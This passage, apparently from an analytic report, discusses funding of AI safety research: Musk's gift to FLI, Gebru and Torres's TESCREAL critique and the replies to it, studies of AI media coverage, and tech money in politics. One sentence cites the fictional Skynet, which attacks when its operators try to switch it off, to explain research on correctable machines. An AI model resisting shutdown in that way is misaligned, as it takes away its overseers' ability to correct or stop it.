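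Open Philanthropy suspected that some applicants to FLI had relabelled work they would have done anyway. If it was right, they are a clearer example of people seeking grants by anticipating what a donor wanted, and the donor's money changed their proposals more than their research.

### Gebru's argument about money and AI research

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, known for her work on bias in AI, thinks the donors changed much more than this. "Research priorities follow the funding," she wrote in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (November 2022). She named Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Moskovitz, Buterin, Delo and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed that month. Her main example was OpenAI. She argued that rich people who feared a badly designed AGI funded it to build a good one, and that its GPT-3 language model set off a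 race to build larger models, which spread hateful text and disinformation.

This claim is weak when applied to grants for safety research, at least for the early years. Musk's $10 million to FLI was less than 2 percent of the total in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial-Intelligence Programs and Research* (2018), which counts gifts publicly announced since 2015. Most of the money was for developing AI or teaching people to develop it. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, gave $125 million to his own AI institute, and the financier Stephen Schwarzman gave $350 million for a computing college at MIT. The count covers only nine donors and leaves out Open Philanthropy and Buterin, so the real share for safety was higher, but AI philanthropy as a whole was not following the safety donors.

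Gebru's argument is much stronger for OpenAI. Musk gave OpenAI far more than he gave FLI, and OpenAI probably did more to change what AI researchers worked on than all 47 of FLI's grants. But by the time OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, Musk had left the board and Microsoft had invested $1 billion. Commercial investors paid for most of the laboratory's growth after the donors helped create it.

### Murderous robots and Skynet

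The car website Jalopnik told readers that Musk was protecting them from a robot that might kick their wife's head across a room. Engadget's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet* referred to the military computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

The grants that followed had little to do with murderous robots. The largest paid for a policy centre, and others paid for workshops, forecasts, work in economics and law, and computer programs that infer what people want. Heather Roff's project on human control of weapons came closest, but it dealt with weapons that armies might deliberately build.

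The Skynet comparison was a little fairer, because Skynet attacks when its operators try to switch it off, and MIRI was studying how to build a machine that would let people correct it. The articles also contained more serious material that readers missed if they saw only the headlines. Engadget explained the aim reasonably well, as making sure that more intelligent computers would still listen to people. It also quoted FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre, who said that little money had gone into ensuring that AI would do more good than harm. Jalopnik reproduced FLI's sober statement below its jokes.

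Musk had encouraged this kind of coverage. In his October 2014 talk at MIT he compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and he announced the gift on Twitter with a pun: "It's all fun & games until someone loses an I". The gift added to existing media attention. A month before he gave anything, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described the media as "buzzing" with worries about AI, and attributed this to remarks by Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking and to Bostrom's book.

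Two years later, reporters described a gift with a different purpose in the same way. In an article from the technology site Digital Trends, Fox News reported that entrepreneurs and charities had pledged $27 million "to protect humanity from destructive artificial intelligence". The money was for the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, which dealt with problems such as unfair risk scores in courts. The article later explained this, giving the example of an algorithm that showed women advertisements for lower-paid jobs and quoting the Knight Foundation's president, Alberto Ibargüen, who said that "even algorithms have parents" whose values they inherit. It also mentioned Musk and OpenAI, although neither had any part in the fund.

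### What studies of AI coverage found

These headlines were not typical of reporting on AI. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million New York Times articles published since 1986 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to read each paragraph and record the hopes and fears it expressed. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the 30 years.

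The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period. But Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions, and they counted a paragraph if just one of its three readers noticed the fear. When they checked this method on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. The trend is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

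The timing also limits how much of the rise in AI coverage Musk could have caused. Coverage began to rise sharply in late 2009, shortly after the New York Times put a meeting of worried computer scientists on its front page. That meeting took place five years before Musk's warnings. Horvitz had helped organise it, so he was not a detached observer.

Musk was nevertheless prominent in later coverage. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) summarises a study of six British news outlets over eight months, in which 12 percent of articles on AI mentioned him, though some of those may have been about Tesla's cars. Nearly 60 percent of all the articles concerned industry products, announcements and projects. A third relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics. The Reuters Institute's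 *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a later review, also describes AI coverage as led by industry and generally positive.

Famous people may have had more effect on governments than on the average news story. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traces warnings about AI from 2014 to 2018 through the press and into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Many came from people who had made their names in other fields. Galanos found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate, although researchers from the leading laboratories had signed FLI's letter. Even where officials repeated a warning, a chronology like this can't show what they would have written without it.

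Musk's fame often brought him more attention than people who knew more about AI safety. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* opens with warnings from Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates before it turns to Yudkowsky, who had set out the argument years earlier. Political leaders from several countries attended Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but UnHerd's *What Elon Musk can teach Rishi Sunak* (2023) called Musk the "de facto guest-of-honour". ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, collects his warnings from 2014 to 2023 on its page *AI Industry Leaders*.

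His name has mattered less to how people see AI since chatbots became popular. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites a study by Sanguinetti and Palomo, who found that AI coverage increased and became more negative after ChatGPT appeared. No study seems to have tested whether learning who paid for the research changes how seriously people take AI risk.

### The TESCREAL paper

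Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres set out the most influential case against the donors' ideas in a paper in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Torres had once been a longtermist, someone who thinks effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. The two coined the word TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

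TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope that people will settle space and become, or create, minds very different from today's. Gebru and Torres regard the seven as one "bundle" that drives the race to build AGI.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes their evidence. They read what leading figures in the seven movements had written, used investigative reporting to follow money between organisations, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism. From this they argued that the movements have four things in common:

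- Eugenicists developed transhumanism in the twentieth century, and the other movements grew out of it or have close ties to it. Many people, including Musk and Altman, belong to several.
- They promise a technological paradise and warn of an apocalypse, often in the same breath.
- Some of their leading figures have made racist or otherwise discriminatory statements, and the movements attach great importance to IQ, as the early eugenicists did.
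- They have rich and powerful supporters. Gebru and Torres name Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman, Moskovitz, Buterin, Bankman-Fried and the investor Marc Andreessen, and say these people have contributed tens of billions of dollars.

Their argument about safety does not depend on this history. Engineers can test a system with a specific purpose, such as reading X-rays, by checking how well it does that job. They cannot design adequate tests for a system meant to do any task, because nobody can list everything it might do. Gebru and Torres conclude that "safe AGI" makes no sense as an engineering goal, and that companies use the phrase to look responsible while they release harmful products. They want researchers to build systems with narrow, well-defined uses.

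This is their best argument. Yudkowsky, one of the people they criticise, also thinks that nobody knows how to build AGI safely.

The claim about money is weaker. Thiel's gifts to MIRI, Musk's to FLI and OpenAI, and the whole ethics fund come to less than $80 million. A total in the tens of billions probably counts commercial investment or giving to other causes, and someone who buys shares in an AI company may simply want a profit.

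The history is partly right. The Singularity Institute began among transhumanists who wanted to build a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky would fit most of the seven labels. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But a movement's origins don't show what its members believe now. A researcher who joined after reading Russell's work on learning preferences may never have thought about eugenics.

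### Replies to the paper

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share, such as the belief that AI will decide humanity's future. Brennan compares these assumptions to the belief in voting and free speech that Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan argues that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the ideas as if they accepted all of them. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, while Andreessen thinks delaying it would lead to the deaths of people AI could have saved.

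Torres answers that effective altruists and the "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, quotes this remark. Both descriptions can be true. Shared hopes help explain why people began trying to build AGI, but they are little help in predicting who will support a particular law, because Yudkowsky and Andreessen would vote on opposite sides.

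Brennan also disputes that concern for future people leads to neglect of the living. Much of the harm from climate change will fall on people not yet born, so anyone who worries about it already cares about them. Large funders such as Open Philanthropy also support work that helps people now. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because whether someone puts AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they think AI may kill everyone within 30 years. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which puts them closer to Yudkowsky on policy than the label suggests.

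James Hughes, a transhumanist who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, also replied to the critique, from the left. They wrote that it resembles a conspiracy theory and that the left should develop its own hopeful view of technology, and they were still making that case in July 2025 on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times*. "Conspiracy theory" is too strong, because the overlaps in people and money are real and mostly public. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the EA Forum, uses the critics' historical method on them, tracing their language to religious and political arguments of the early and middle twentieth century. It has the same weakness as the original critique, since finding an old source for an idea does not show that the idea is wrong.

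### Whether future risks distract from present harms

Many critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as biased software and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophe, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of a catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, and every group worried more about present harms than about a catastrophe, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

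People concerned about extinction welcomed the result. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, said it showed that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments only measured what people thought after reading some headlines. Readers can worry about two things at once, but foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time. Testing for that kind of distraction would require tracking funders' budgets and legislatures' work over several years.

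Early funding gives only limited support to the claim that money went to future risks instead of present harms. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, which focused on present harms, was much larger than Musk's gift to FLI. But the fund closed after about five years, while Open Philanthropy kept increasing its grants to MIRI up to 2020.

Warnings of extinction, the risk that attracted the early donors, may also be a poor way to win public support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The test measured how well messages might mobilise people, not whether the warnings are true.

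### Tech money in the politics of 2025 and 2026

Critics on the left point to the donors to argue that AI safety serves the industry. DAIR says the movement to build AGI uses the language of safety to concentrate power and avoid accountability. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, an academic article, argues that faith in technology as a way out of politics now greatly influences large technology companies and the US government.

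Opponents of regulation describe many of the same people as a threat to the industry. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured strict rules for AI. Thiel gave his lectures on the Antichrist that autumn. In October David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said that Anthropic was spreading fear to get regulations that would suit it and hurt start-ups.

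Anthropic's early funding leaves it open to criticism from both sides. Gebru pointed out in Wired that most of the $704 million it had raised by late 2022 came from Tallinn, Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and others like them. Tallinn and Moskovitz also funded AI safety charities, so a law those charities wanted might in principle raise the value of the two men's Anthropic shares.

This is more plausible for some laws than for others. A large company can afford to test its models and publish the results more easily than a small one can, so it might gain from a rule that requires this. It is much harder to see how an AI company's shareholders would profit if AI development stopped, as MIRI wants. FLI's 2023 pause letter would have applied to Anthropic as well as to its competitors. Torres, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, uses the bundle to explain that letter,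 which is an explanation based on shared ideology rather than profit.

People who call AI safety a threat to the industry are right about MIRI, but not about everyone funded by the same donors. Much of the donors' money has paid for research that AI companies can use, and some of it bought shares in those companies. The donors also don't always agree with the campaigns their money made possible. Buterin, for example, objected to FLI's political work.
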